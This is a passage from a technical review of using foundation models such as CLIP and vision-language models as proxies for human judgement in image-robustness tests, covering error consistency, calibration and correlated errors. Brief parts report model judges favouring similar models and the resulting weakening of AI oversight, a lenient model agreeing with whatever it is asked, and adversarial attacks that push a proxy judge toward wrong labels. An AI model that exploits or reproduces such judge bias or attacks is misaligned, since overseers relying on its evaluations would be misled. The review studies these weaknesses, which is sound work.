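| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 53.4% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 55.2% | 54.1% | 67.5% |

The 55.2% for the best person is the average of six best scores, one for each distortion. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so each best score is the highest among about six people, and no single person achieved the overall figure.

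GPT-4o comes within about a point of that figure overall, but it is 15 points behind the best person on mosaics and 14 points ahead on geometric shapes. With geometric shapes, it recovers the source label for 54.2% of images, against 34.3% for the average person. If GPT-4o were used to filter these images, the average person would mislabel at least 37% of the ones it accepted. Li and colleagues suspect that models use what is left of the background when shapes or stickers cover the object. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of it.

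Error consistency between people and models was low, ranging from 0 to 0.4 (a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.15 to 0.45). If a model and a person each classify half of the images correctly and their error consistency is 0.4, the person misclassifies 15 of every 50 images that the model accepts.

Some of the low values may reflect the models' higher accuracy. On the luminance checkerboard, EVA-G is so much more accurate than the average person that its error consistency could not exceed about 0.06. Li and colleagues also collected only one human answer per image, so they could not calculate the error consistency between two people to use as a ceiling. If two people would only reach 0.5 on these images, a model's score of 0.4 would be a good result.

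### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in viewing time, in whether they compare models with the average or the best person, and in their choice of corruptions and models. The first two differences can't explain why models did well in LAION-C, because both should have helped people there. Its participants had more than twelve times as long to look, and its headline comparison uses the best of them.

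Differences in the corruptions and models are more likely explanations. Shen and colleagues found the widest gap on blur, which is not in LAION-C. LAION-C includes three distortions on which the best models are far ahead of people. Shen and colleagues also tested eight variants of ResNet-50, and their only model trained to match images with text was a small CLIP. Li and colleagues tested 58 models, including several of the largest image classifiers then available.

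The headline results also depend on what counts as matching people. Shen and colleagues require a model to keep up with people at every level of damage. By that standard, no model in LAION-C would have matched people on vertical lines either, because people beat every model on the strongest ones. A test using only very heavy noise would have made Shen and colleagues' best models look superhuman. ImageNet-C is closer to such a test, as it contains almost no Gaussian-noise images with damage below 0.5.

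Shen and colleagues also found that people's accuracy fell in almost the same way under four kinds of noise, including Gaussian and uniform noise, but most models did better relative to people under uniform noise. Human results for either Gaussian or uniform noise can therefore be used for the other. A proxy that agrees with people under uniform noise still needs a separate check under Gaussian noise, even though most people would struggle to tell the two apart.

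### How long people look

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of viewing time directly in *HumanVQA*, though on uncorrupted benchmark pictures. They had 153 people answer questions about 960 pictures. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing it.

In the main part of the study, which gave two answer options, people were right 66.9% of the time when they glimpsed the image before seeing the question, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the first group and only 6 beat the second. The six included two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The number of answer options affected human accuracy even more. On a subset of the questions, people scored 16 to 21 points lower with the original set of up to five options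 than with two.

Published reports rarely give these details. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports introducing benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human score, only one gave a time limit for its human annotators, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Viewing time also affects which model resembles people most. Kang and colleagues compared each model's mistakes with the majority answer of each group of viewers. The mistakes of CLIP and similar models overlapped most with those of people who only glimpsed the picture, about as much as the models' accuracy would predict. The mistakes of vision-language models that answer in words overlapped most, on average, with those of people who looked for as long as they liked, and more than accuracy alone would predict. This is a reason to prefer a vision-language model to CLIP as the proxy if the human label is meant to come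 from a careful look, although the finding may not hold for corrupted images.

Each model also correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. For the stronger vision-language models, about three-quarters of these questions came from three benchmarks. Kang and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to make out small targets in large pictures on a screen of fixed size. A proxy that receives the full-resolution file could have the same advantage over people. People and proxy should therefore judge the image at the same resolution, or the proxy may accept an image because of details that people could not see.

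### Agreement at different levels of difficulty

Averages over a whole benchmark mix images that almost everyone recognises with images that nobody does. Xu and colleagues separated these images, using existing laboratory data on photographs from 16 classes. The data cover 65 conditions, each with one type of distortion at one strength, and four participants per condition.

A blur setting and a noise setting have no common scale, so Xu and colleagues rated each condition by how much harder it was for people than undistorted photographs. They converted each accuracy $a$ to log-odds, $l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and calculated

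$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ is the average for the distorted photographs, and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ and $s_{ud}$ are the average and standard deviation for the undistorted ones. On undistorted photographs the average was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If people average 60% under some distortion, their log-odds are about 0.41, and the score is (0.41 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −6.2. Two distortions with this score are equally hard for people, however different they look.

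A clustering method then sorted the conditions into four groups, from nearly undistorted to extreme. People did better than chance in 54 of the 65 conditions. The other 11 form the extreme group, which Xu and colleagues left out of the model comparison because there was no meaningful human recognition for models to agree with. A filter would still need to reject all the images in this group.

The team compared 31 models with people on the two middle groups. They averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement, then divided the result by the human–human value for the same condition.

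| Difficulty for people | Closer to people | Further from people |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Vision-language models, convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision-language models, vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

The table follows the order in the paper's detailed results, although the paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and transformers. Convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, had an error consistency close to zero under severe blur and severe uniform noise. The vision-language models tested were versions of CLIP and the similar BLIP, so the result supports choosing CLIP over a classifier trained only on ImageNet. It provides little evidence about newer models that answer in words.

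On the combined measure, none of the 31 models came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. With four participants, each condition has only six pairs of people, so the estimate of human agreement for any one condition is rough, but the gap appeared across most distortions.

The two measures sometimes gave different results. Under moderate distortion, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement. Xu and colleagues think that a moderately damaged picture often suggests one particular wrong class, which misleads both people and models. A labeller might therefore reproduce some human mistakes quite well. When contrast was severely reduced, however, people agreed strongly on which images they could recognise but hardly at all on what the others showed. A filter could still work there, but a labeller would have no stable human label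 to reproduce. A proxy that passes a check at moderate difficulty may fail at severe difficulty, so an average over both can be misleading.

### Frontier models and the ceiling

Some newer models have reached the ceiling on a different task, recognising objects from their silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects from 16 classes and compared them with ten people who had classified the same silhouettes in an earlier study. A silhouette keeps the outline but loses colour, texture and interior detail, so the task resembles recognising a badly degraded photograph.

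Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of these matched the error consistency between pairs of people. All four were closed commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The median error consistency of the other 30 was 78% of the human value. With only 80 silhouettes, the estimates are uncertain, and the top four of 45 models probably scored so high partly by chance. Still, the results are good evidence that current models can reach the ceiling Xu and colleagues described, at least for shapes.

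Accuracy was a poor guide to which models were most like people. When Athreya and Malladi ranked the models by accuracy and again by error consistency, 37% of all pairs changed order. SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared few of their mistakes. CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly reached the human ceiling for error consistency. The silhouette results are a reason to check a SigLIP model's agreement with people before using it instead of CLIP as a proxy, even though Kisel and colleagues found SigLIP 2 strong on clean photographs. These results may not fully carry over, because CLIP classified the silhouettes by comparing them with average examples of each class, whereas a CLIP proxy works from written class names.

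Agreement with people on one task also only weakly predicted agreement on another. The study had three other tasks, such as choosing the odd one out among three colours or three objects. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tasks. A proxy chosen for its human-like answers on silhouettes could therefore be no more human-like than the average model on noisy or restyled photographs.

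### Models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models to label images or check descriptions, and some compare the results with human labels. These tasks vary a lot in how closely they resemble judging a perturbed image, but people often cite high agreement on one task as a reason to trust the model more widely.

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to check whether descriptions of picture puzzles were correct. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) edited the internal workings of image generators and had people and the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B label the resulting images. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gave an object an invented name, altered the object step by step, and asked people and five models whether the name still applied.

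| Study | What the model judged | Agreement with people | Similarity to judging a perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Does this description fit the puzzle? | 92.8%, kappa 0.86 | Low |
| Mazur and colleagues, colour test | Is the object intact, and what colour is it? | 88%, kappa 0.76 | Moderate |
| Mazur and colleagues, bat test | Is this still a baseball bat? | 49%, kappa 0.34 | High |
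| Tür and colleagues | Does the altered object keep its name? | Rank correlation 0.69 to 0.93 | High |

The 92.8% in the puzzle study comes from 1,045 descriptions written by five models. GPT-5.2 received the picture, the description and a reference description that a person had verified, so it could do much of the task by comparing two texts. A model used as a proxy for human judgement has no verified description of the perturbed image to compare against.

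Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same descriptions, and it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97.4% of them. But agreement between two models can't replace a comparison with people. GPT-5.2 disagreed with people on about 75 descriptions and with Claude on about 27, so both models contradicted the human annotation on at least 48. Some of those may be human errors.

Mazur and colleagues' colour test shows that a model's labels can fail to reveal a small difference between methods even when overall agreement with people is high. The team compared two ways of making the generator draw an object in an unusual colour and measured how often each destroyed the object. A human annotator judged the object destroyed in 13.8% of images with the first method and 21.7% with the second, a difference of 7.9 points. With the model's labels, the difference shrank to 2.5 points and was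 no longer statistically significant.

With 240 images per method, the difference the annotator found between methods is only 19 images. The model disagreed with the annotator on about 115 of the 960 images compared, which is easily enough to hide that difference. When a proxy supplies the labels in a robustness test, its disagreements with people could also hide a gap of a few points between two classifiers.

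The bat test is the closest match to a validity check. The edits were meant to make a baseball bat unrecognisable while leaving a stick-like shape, and one possible answer was that the bat was still recognisable. People no longer recognised a baseball bat in 114 of the objects, but the model classified 53 of these as a clear bat. Used as a filter, it would have accepted almost half of the objects that people no longer saw as bats.

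The human annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time on this test, so an unclear question doesn't fully explain their disagreement with the model. Both people and the model received the prompt and the unedited picture alongside the edited one, which may have made the model more likely to identify a bat. A proxy that receives only the perturbed image might do better. The model also ran with its reasoning mode switched off.

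Tür and colleagues found the same leniency in five other models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirty people rated whether the same name applied to both pictures in 800 pairs, from 1 (clearly not) to 7 (clearly yes), with three ratings per pair. The models ranked the pairs much as people did, and both were most sensitive to added or missing parts. But halfway through the series of changes, the average human rating for objects with deformed shapes or missing parts was below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. A filter that accepted every pair the models rated above the midpoint of the scale would keep many objects that people no longer considered the same thing.

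A stricter cut-off could correct part of this, since the order of the ratings is mostly right, but setting it would require human ratings. A stricter cut-off also wouldn't help with a model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked. Qwen2-VL, one of the open models, gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases when the team showed it two entirely different objects.

The leniency may be weaker in an ordinary robustness test, because people were strictest about objects they had never seen before, and ImageNet classes are mostly familiar. By the end of the series, people rated unfamiliar objects about two points lower than familiar ones. The human trials covered only changes to things like shape, parts, texture and style, so they don't show how the models would compare with people on noise or pixelation. The models in this study were small or already old when it appeared. The results on silhouettes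 and on Kang and colleagues' undamaged pictures don't show whether newer models could do a validity check, which requires telling when people can no longer recognise a noisy, blurred or repainted object.

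## Where foundation models misread perturbed images themselves

Testers perturb images because perturbations make classifiers fail. A foundation model used as a proxy is also a classifier, so it can lose accuracy on the images it has to judge.

### Everyday edits

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how much ordinary edits change the embeddings produced by four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2. They used nine edits, including JPEG compression, brightness changes, frost and several kinds of blur. They applied each edit to each photograph at five strengths and compared the embeddings of the five resulting images.

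Their main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all these embeddings:

$$R = \min_{c}\,\max_{k}\,\|f(P(x,k)) - c\|_2$$

Here $P(x,k)$ is the photograph $x$ edited at strength $k$, $f$ is the model and $c$ is the centre of the ball. $R$ is 0 if the edit leaves the embedding unchanged, and it cannot exceed 1 because every embedding has length 1. Under JPEG compression, $R$ averaged 0.084 for a large CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINOv2 model of the same size. Under defocus blur, the order reversed, and $R$ averaged 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, so a larger CLIP model isn't necessarily a safer proxy.

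The edits also reduced accuracy. CLIP classified images by choosing among written class names, while DINOv2 used an extra layer trained on labelled photographs. Food101 contains photographs of 101 dishes.

| Edit | CLIP on ImageNet | DINOv2 on ImageNet | CLIP on Food101 | DINOv2 on Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
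| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

A filter accepts an image when the proxy gives the source label, so these accuracies are also acceptance rates. This CLIP model would reject 41% of the ImageNet photographs with glass blur, compared with 31.6% of the unedited ones. On Food101, frost raises the rejection rate from 8% to 20.7%. Liu and colleagues chose perturbation strengths that occur in ordinary image editing, so many of the extra rejections are probably mistakes, although there are no human labels to confirm this.

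Accuracy fell roughly linearly as $R$ rose. Once a tester has fitted that line on labelled photographs, they can use $R$ to predict how much accuracy a proxy will lose on new photographs without labelling them.

Liu and colleagues also trained CLIP to keep the embeddings of compressed photographs close to those of the originals, and this training barely changed its accuracy on clean photographs. Keeping the embeddings close improves a model under test, but it can make a filter too insensitive to compression. A model that gave every version of a photograph the same embedding would have a perfect $R$ of 0, yet it would still label a photograph "ladle" after compression had made the ladle unrecognisable. Jacobsen and colleagues described this invariance failure.

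Stronger perturbations have much larger effects. *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?* (Chandhok and Tandon, 2024), a small student project, tested versions of CLIP and CoCa, which supply two of the three votes in the final FMR proxy. On photographs from 20 everyday classes, the strongest Gaussian noise cut CLIP's accuracy from 94.2% to 36.3% and CoCa's from 97.0% to 52.8%. If both models get an image wrong, the source label cannot win a three-way vote. At these accuracies, both would be wrong on between 11% and 47% of the noisiest photographs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. A third model, BLIP2, was less accurate on clean photographs (81.0%) but more accurate under the same noise (67.0%), so clean accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a proxy.

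### Answers that change back and forth

Vision-language models that answer in words have similar problems. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces BENCH-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and tests 13 models on it with 19 types of corruption at five severities. The paper selects these questions from an initial 4,000, favouring those on which three small models changed their answers as the severity changed. BENCH-C therefore exaggerates failure rates, but it is useful for studying the ways models fail.

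Averaged over all corruptions, every model lost accuracy, by between 4.0 and 11.5 percentage points. Yet Sui and colleagues report that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the predictions less reliable. The two findings are compatible because a change in accuracy is the difference between gains and losses:

| Answer on the clean picture | Answer on the corrupted picture | Share of cases |
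|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but 16.9% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a mild blur turned 6% of answers from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy would rise by 2 points even though 14% had flipped. Sui and colleagues think the changes from wrong to right mostly reflect unstable predictions, not better recognition.

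A filter that returns only yes or no hides this instability. Suppose a proxy gives "ladle" a 95% probability on a clean photograph. On a blurred version, it gives "ladle" 41% and "spatula" 40%. It accepts both images, although one more small change could reverse its answer on the blurred one. Many final images in an FMR test may be this borderline.

In BENCH-C, some answers were also wrong at one severity and right again at a higher one. A single mistake like this would end an FMR search early, because the search stops the first time the proxy rejects an image. If a proxy wrongly rejected 1% of valid images at each of 50 steps, and these mistakes were independent, about 40% of searches would end too soon. The real share should be lower, because neighbouring steps differ so little that the mistakes would cluster on the same images.

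A tester can recover some of the lost information by recording the proxy's probability for the source label, or by requiring the same answer on several slightly altered copies of the image. If a closed model's probabilities aren't available, the tester can ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. Sui and colleagues tried this on 100 questions with Qwen3-VL-Plus, and their reliability score was almost the same as with the model's actual probabilities (−0.036 against −0.037).

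However, most correct answers seem to have lost little probability. When an answer stayed right after corruption, its probability fell by 1.9 percentage points on average. The instability is therefore likely to matter most for borderline images.

### Deliberate errors that evaluators missed

Researchers also use vision-language models to grade pictures made by image generators. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four such models would notice deliberately added errors. An image generator made a correct picture for each of 750 prompts. A language model wrote instructions for adding specific errors, and the generator edited the pictures to include them. The errors included a dog in place of a cat, a shadow pointing towards the light and a shop sign reading "COEFEE".

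Human annotators, including the researchers, checked every edit. They saw the original and edited pictures side by side, along with the instruction and a description of the intended error. They kept an edit as an error only if it was subtle but still deserved a lower grade, and they put harmless edits in a separate group. This left 1,844 pictures with errors and 519 with harmless edits. Because the annotators knew what to look for, their labels show that an error is present but not that a person would notice it unprompted.

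The table shows how often each model missed the error. With a single picture, a miss means the grade didn't change. With the correct picture as a reference, it means the faulty picture got full marks. In a comparison, it means the model didn't clearly prefer the correct picture.

| What the model had to do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade one picture | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
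| Grade one picture on listed criteria | 33.0% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| Grade it with the correct picture as a reference | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| Compare two pictures on listed criteria | 17.7% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.9% |

Violations of physics or common sense, such as ice that hasn't melted when it should have, were the hardest errors for the models to detect, both in single pictures and in comparisons. Clashes of style and incomplete scenes were the easiest. When the models had a reference, errors in written text were particularly hard to detect. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and in comparisons it generally made the results worse. The models sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the grade, but counting those mentions as detections improved the results only slightly.

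The models also reacted to harmless edits. When Gemini graded single pictures without listed criteria, its grade changed for 53.8% of the pictures with errors and for 45.3% of those with harmless edits. For the other three models, the difference between the two groups was 9 to 14 percentage points. A changed grade was only weak evidence of an error. The models caught more errors when they compared two pictures, but with listed criteria they also reported a difference in quality for 81% to 89% of the pairs with harmless edits. A filter that rejected every picture the model rated worse than the original would discard many valid pictures.

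These rates don't measure how often the same models would accept an invalid image in a robustness test. The pictures had no added noise or blur, and many of the errors would be irrelevant to a filter because they left the object's class unchanged, as when a glass survives a fall. The most relevant errors, those that replaced the main object, account for only 87 of the 1,844.

The results suggest asking a proxy a narrow question, such as which object the picture shows, instead of asking for an overall grade. It is less clear whether the proxy should also see the original. Khan and colleagues found that a correct picture for comparison helped models spot errors, but in Mazur and colleagues' bat test, a model that saw the original still accepted many objects that people no longer recognised as bats. Finding a difference between two pictures is a different task from deciding whether the object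 has changed class.

### Can a proxy flag its own mistakes?

If a proxy's confidence fell whenever it misread an image, a tester could send the uncertain cases to people. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) examines whether confidence falls this way in three models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers asked 78 questions about pictures, adding noise, blur or JPEG compression at five severities. The models had to state their confidence from 0 to 100% for all but 13 counting questions. The researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

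The models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, which stayed high as their accuracy fell. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. On the counting questions, the models had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number, but in most conditions fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it.

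The team measured the mismatch with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is one group of answers and $n$ is the total number of answers. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the error is 30 percentage points. This error rose with severity for every model and corruption, though only slightly for blur and compression on the easier questions.

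Confidence can still help identify mistakes when calibration error is high. A model that states 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong is overconfident, but flagging answers below 90% would catch every mistake. A model that always states 80% and is right 80% of the time has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. Stated confidence barely changed when the images were damaged, which is more worrying than the high calibration error. With only 78 questions and such old models, this is weak evidence about current ones.

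The BENCH-C results cover newer models, but they concern the probabilities of the answer options, not stated confidence. Where corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the published averages imply that the model's probability for the right answer on the clean image and its probability for the wrong answer on the corrupted image add up to 1.679. Since the first cannot exceed 1, the wrong answers must have had an average probability of at least 67.9%. A 50% cut-off would therefore accept many of them.

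Comparing a model's uncertainty on the clean and perturbed versions of a picture may work better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' uncertainty rose by an average of 0.106 when a right answer became wrong and 0.029 when it stayed right. Testers usually have the clean photograph, so they could send the perturbed version to people when the proxy's uncertainty rises sharply. However, the individual cases may overlap too much for this to work well.

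Letting the proxy decline to answer may also help. GPT-4V refused most often on the hard questions and was the best calibrated of the three models on them. Borszukovszki and colleagues found that models recognised heavy blur as damage more readily than noise, and sometimes mistook noisy images for pointillist paintings.

Even a perfectly calibrated proxy would assign high confidence to its label for a ladle that it can recognise but people can't. To flag such images, it would have to estimate whether people could recognise the object, as well as identify it.

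### Attacks on the judge

A deliberate attack can also change a proxy's answer. In a quick experiment, Zhang and colleagues attacked CLIP to push it towards a chosen wrong class. Over 80 steps, CLIP's probability for the right class fell from 67% to 18%, and its probability for the wrong class rose from under 1% to 33%. The wrong class overtook the right one only after step 60, later than in XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained network, where this happened by step 40.

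Zhang and colleagues reply that operators can hide CLIP's weights and gradients from attackers, that CLIP resists attacks designed for other models, and that a vote among several models adds protection.

Hiding the proxy's weights makes little difference to the paper's own protocol, because the search follows the tested model's gradient and needs only the proxy's label. The CLIP weights the protocol uses are also public. Secrecy would matter if someone wanted to get bad images past the filter, or if a tester made the search follow the proxy's gradient as well. Following that gradient could lead the search to images that exploit the proxy's mistakes, so using only the label is safer.

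A search aimed at the tested model can still mislead the proxy. In the CIFAR-10 transfer experiment, images perturbed to fool one ResNet also greatly reduced the accuracy of eight other networks. The researchers cite their run on photographs they had already attacked as evidence that CLIP resists such transfer, but the rise in FMR in that run suggests the opposite. That attack also made only tiny changes to the images, whereas the search can make visible changes over 50 steps.

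If the search also misleads the proxy, the proxy will reject images that people still recognise. It can also keep the source label on images that people now see as something else. Both mistakes can happen even when the proxy's weights are hidden.

Voting can reduce both, as long as the models fail on different images. If three models each misjudge 10% of the images, the majority misjudges only 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when all three misjudge the same images. The FMR vote probably falls between these two cases, since CLIP and CoCa both learned by matching pictures with text, and strong noise hurt both badly in Chandhok and Tandon's tests.

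## Errors shared by the judging model and the tested model

When a proxy model supplies the labels, the tested model's score is the share of images on which the two models agree. The score therefore counts an answer as correct even when both models make the same mistake. A proxy that mislabels one image in ten can make the tested model look better or worse than it is, depending on how the tested model labels those images.

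Suppose that, on a test with ten classes, the tested model gives the human label for 70% of the images and the proxy gives it for 90%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 63% of the images and both are wrong on 3%. If each model's errors are also spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the two give the same wrong label in a ninth of the cases where both are wrong, which adds 0.3 points to their agreement. The measured score is then 63.3%, almost 7 points too low. If the tested model instead repeats every error the proxy makes, the two agree on the 70% that the tested model gets right and on another 10% that both get wrong, so the measured score is 80%, 10 points too high.

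In general, let $a$ be the tested model's true accuracy, $r$ the share of images on which it is right and the proxy is wrong, and $s$ the share on which both give the same wrong label (the shared errors). Then

$$\text{measured score} = a - r + s$$

| How the errors fall | Both right | Same wrong label | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is right wherever the proxy is wrong | 60% | 0% | 60% |
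| The errors are independent and evenly spread | 63% | 0.3% | 63.3% |
| Both are wrong on 7% of images, with the same label on 60% of those | 67% | 4.2% | 71.2% |
| The tested model repeats every proxy error | 70% | 10% | 80% |

The true accuracies are the same in every row. Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. A tested model with a true accuracy of 85% and independent errors would score 76.7%, which is lower than the score of the model that has a true accuracy of 70% and repeats the proxy's errors.

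When the proxy filters the test images, it removes valid images that both models misclassify, which raises the tested model's score. The score also rises if both models give the source label to an image that people no longer recognise, because the tested model gets credit for an answer that people would reject.

### Evidence from language models

The most detailed measurements of shared errors come from language models answering written questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and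 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. Two models from different companies chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. The fact that a proxy and a tested model come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent.

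Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others, as a tester does when a proxy supplies the labels. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. In the ten-class example, a perfect model would score only 90%, because it would be marked wrong wherever the proxy erred, while a copy of the proxy would score 100%. Some judges also strongly inflated the scores of models from their own company.

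The third row of the table combines the 60% figure with an assumed overlap of 7%. The resulting score is close to the truth only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, and they may not cancel for another tested model.

Some of these shared errors may be correct answers. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure, CAPA, that corrects for accuracy and distinguishes between different wrong answers. Error consistency does only the first, so two models that fail on the same images count as consistent even if one answers "spatula" and the other "plunger". CAPA starts from the probability that two models would agree if each drew its answer from its own stated probabilities:

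$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $o$ runs over the answer options, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities. The agreement expected by chance, with $K$ options per question, is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. CAPA is then $(c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}})/(1 - c_{\text{exp}})$.

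In the ten-class example, if both models put all their probability on one answer, chance agreement is still 63.3%. When the tested model repeats every error the proxy makes, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.633) / (1 − 0.633) = 0.45. If the two models fail on the same images but always choose different wrong classes, CAPA drops to 0.18. Error consistency is 0.41 in both cases.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of other models without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models also resemble accurate judges. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of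 a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had been right less often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% of the time, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, because similarity was only slightly higher on them.

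### Overlap between image models

Both studies concern language models, and image classifiers may behave differently. In vision, a typical proxy and a typical tested model are trained differently, which seems to reduce the errors they share. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models, most with an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%, and measured how often exactly one model in a pair was right. This share was smallest when the two models differed only in their random initialization. It grew when they differed in training settings, then architecture, then training objective, and was largest when they differed in training data.

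The models with different training data included CLIP and ALIGN, both trained on web images and their text. ResNet-50 scored 76.5% alone and ALIGN 75.5%, but combining their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%, so the photographs they got wrong cannot all have been the same. One version of CLIP was better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 was better on plants and animals. A web-trained proxy should therefore share fewer errors with an ImageNet classifier than another ImageNet classifier would. These results are for clean photographs and models that are now old.

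ImageNet classifiers can fail on the same generated images. *RBT4DNN* (2025) tested three of them on pictures generated to meet written requirements and found 932 failures, 36.3% of which were shared by all three. In these shared failures, the classifiers most often answered "cardoon" or "daisy", both large flowers. Some pictures showed a moth on a flower, so the answer named something that was in the picture. A proxy that has to choose one label could easily make the same choice.

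Vision-language models also share errors with each other. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models from eight families on three sets of questions about pictures. Their errors overlapped so much that the 17 models were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong although the best model was right.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), provides the closest evidence on perturbed images. They tested 44 classifiers, including CLIP-type models and ordinary ImageNet classifiers, on 500 photographs and on versions that a camera had recaptured from a screen or a print under varied settings. For each wrong answer on a clean photograph, they counted how many models from other groups gave the same wrong answer.

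| Wrong answer on the clean photograph | Still given after screen recapture | Still given after print recapture |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by at least 75% of models from other groups | 61% | 19% |
| Shared by at most 25% | 27% | 6% |

Widely shared errors were more than twice as likely to persist after recapture, so errors that a proxy and a tested model share on clean photographs will often carry over into a robustness test. The counts behind the percentages imply that widely shared errors were also much rarer, with 304 wrong answers on clean photographs in the first row and 1,476 in the second. The table counts each answer once for every recapture setting, 54 times for screens and 162 times for prints, so the samples are smaller than the counts suggest.

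Wei and colleagues did not control for the models' confidence, which might explain part of the difference. Some widely shared answers may also be correct. According to a separate set of annotations, the original ImageNet label was wrong for 49 of the 473 photographs that the team could check.

Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why models fail together. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared three systems that recognise facial expressions. All three were right, or all three were wrong, more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and the faces that all three misread didn't seem harder for people to read.

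None of these studies measures how often a particular proxy and a particular ImageNet classifier give the same wrong label on perturbed images, which is what a tester needs to know.

### Why image models fail together

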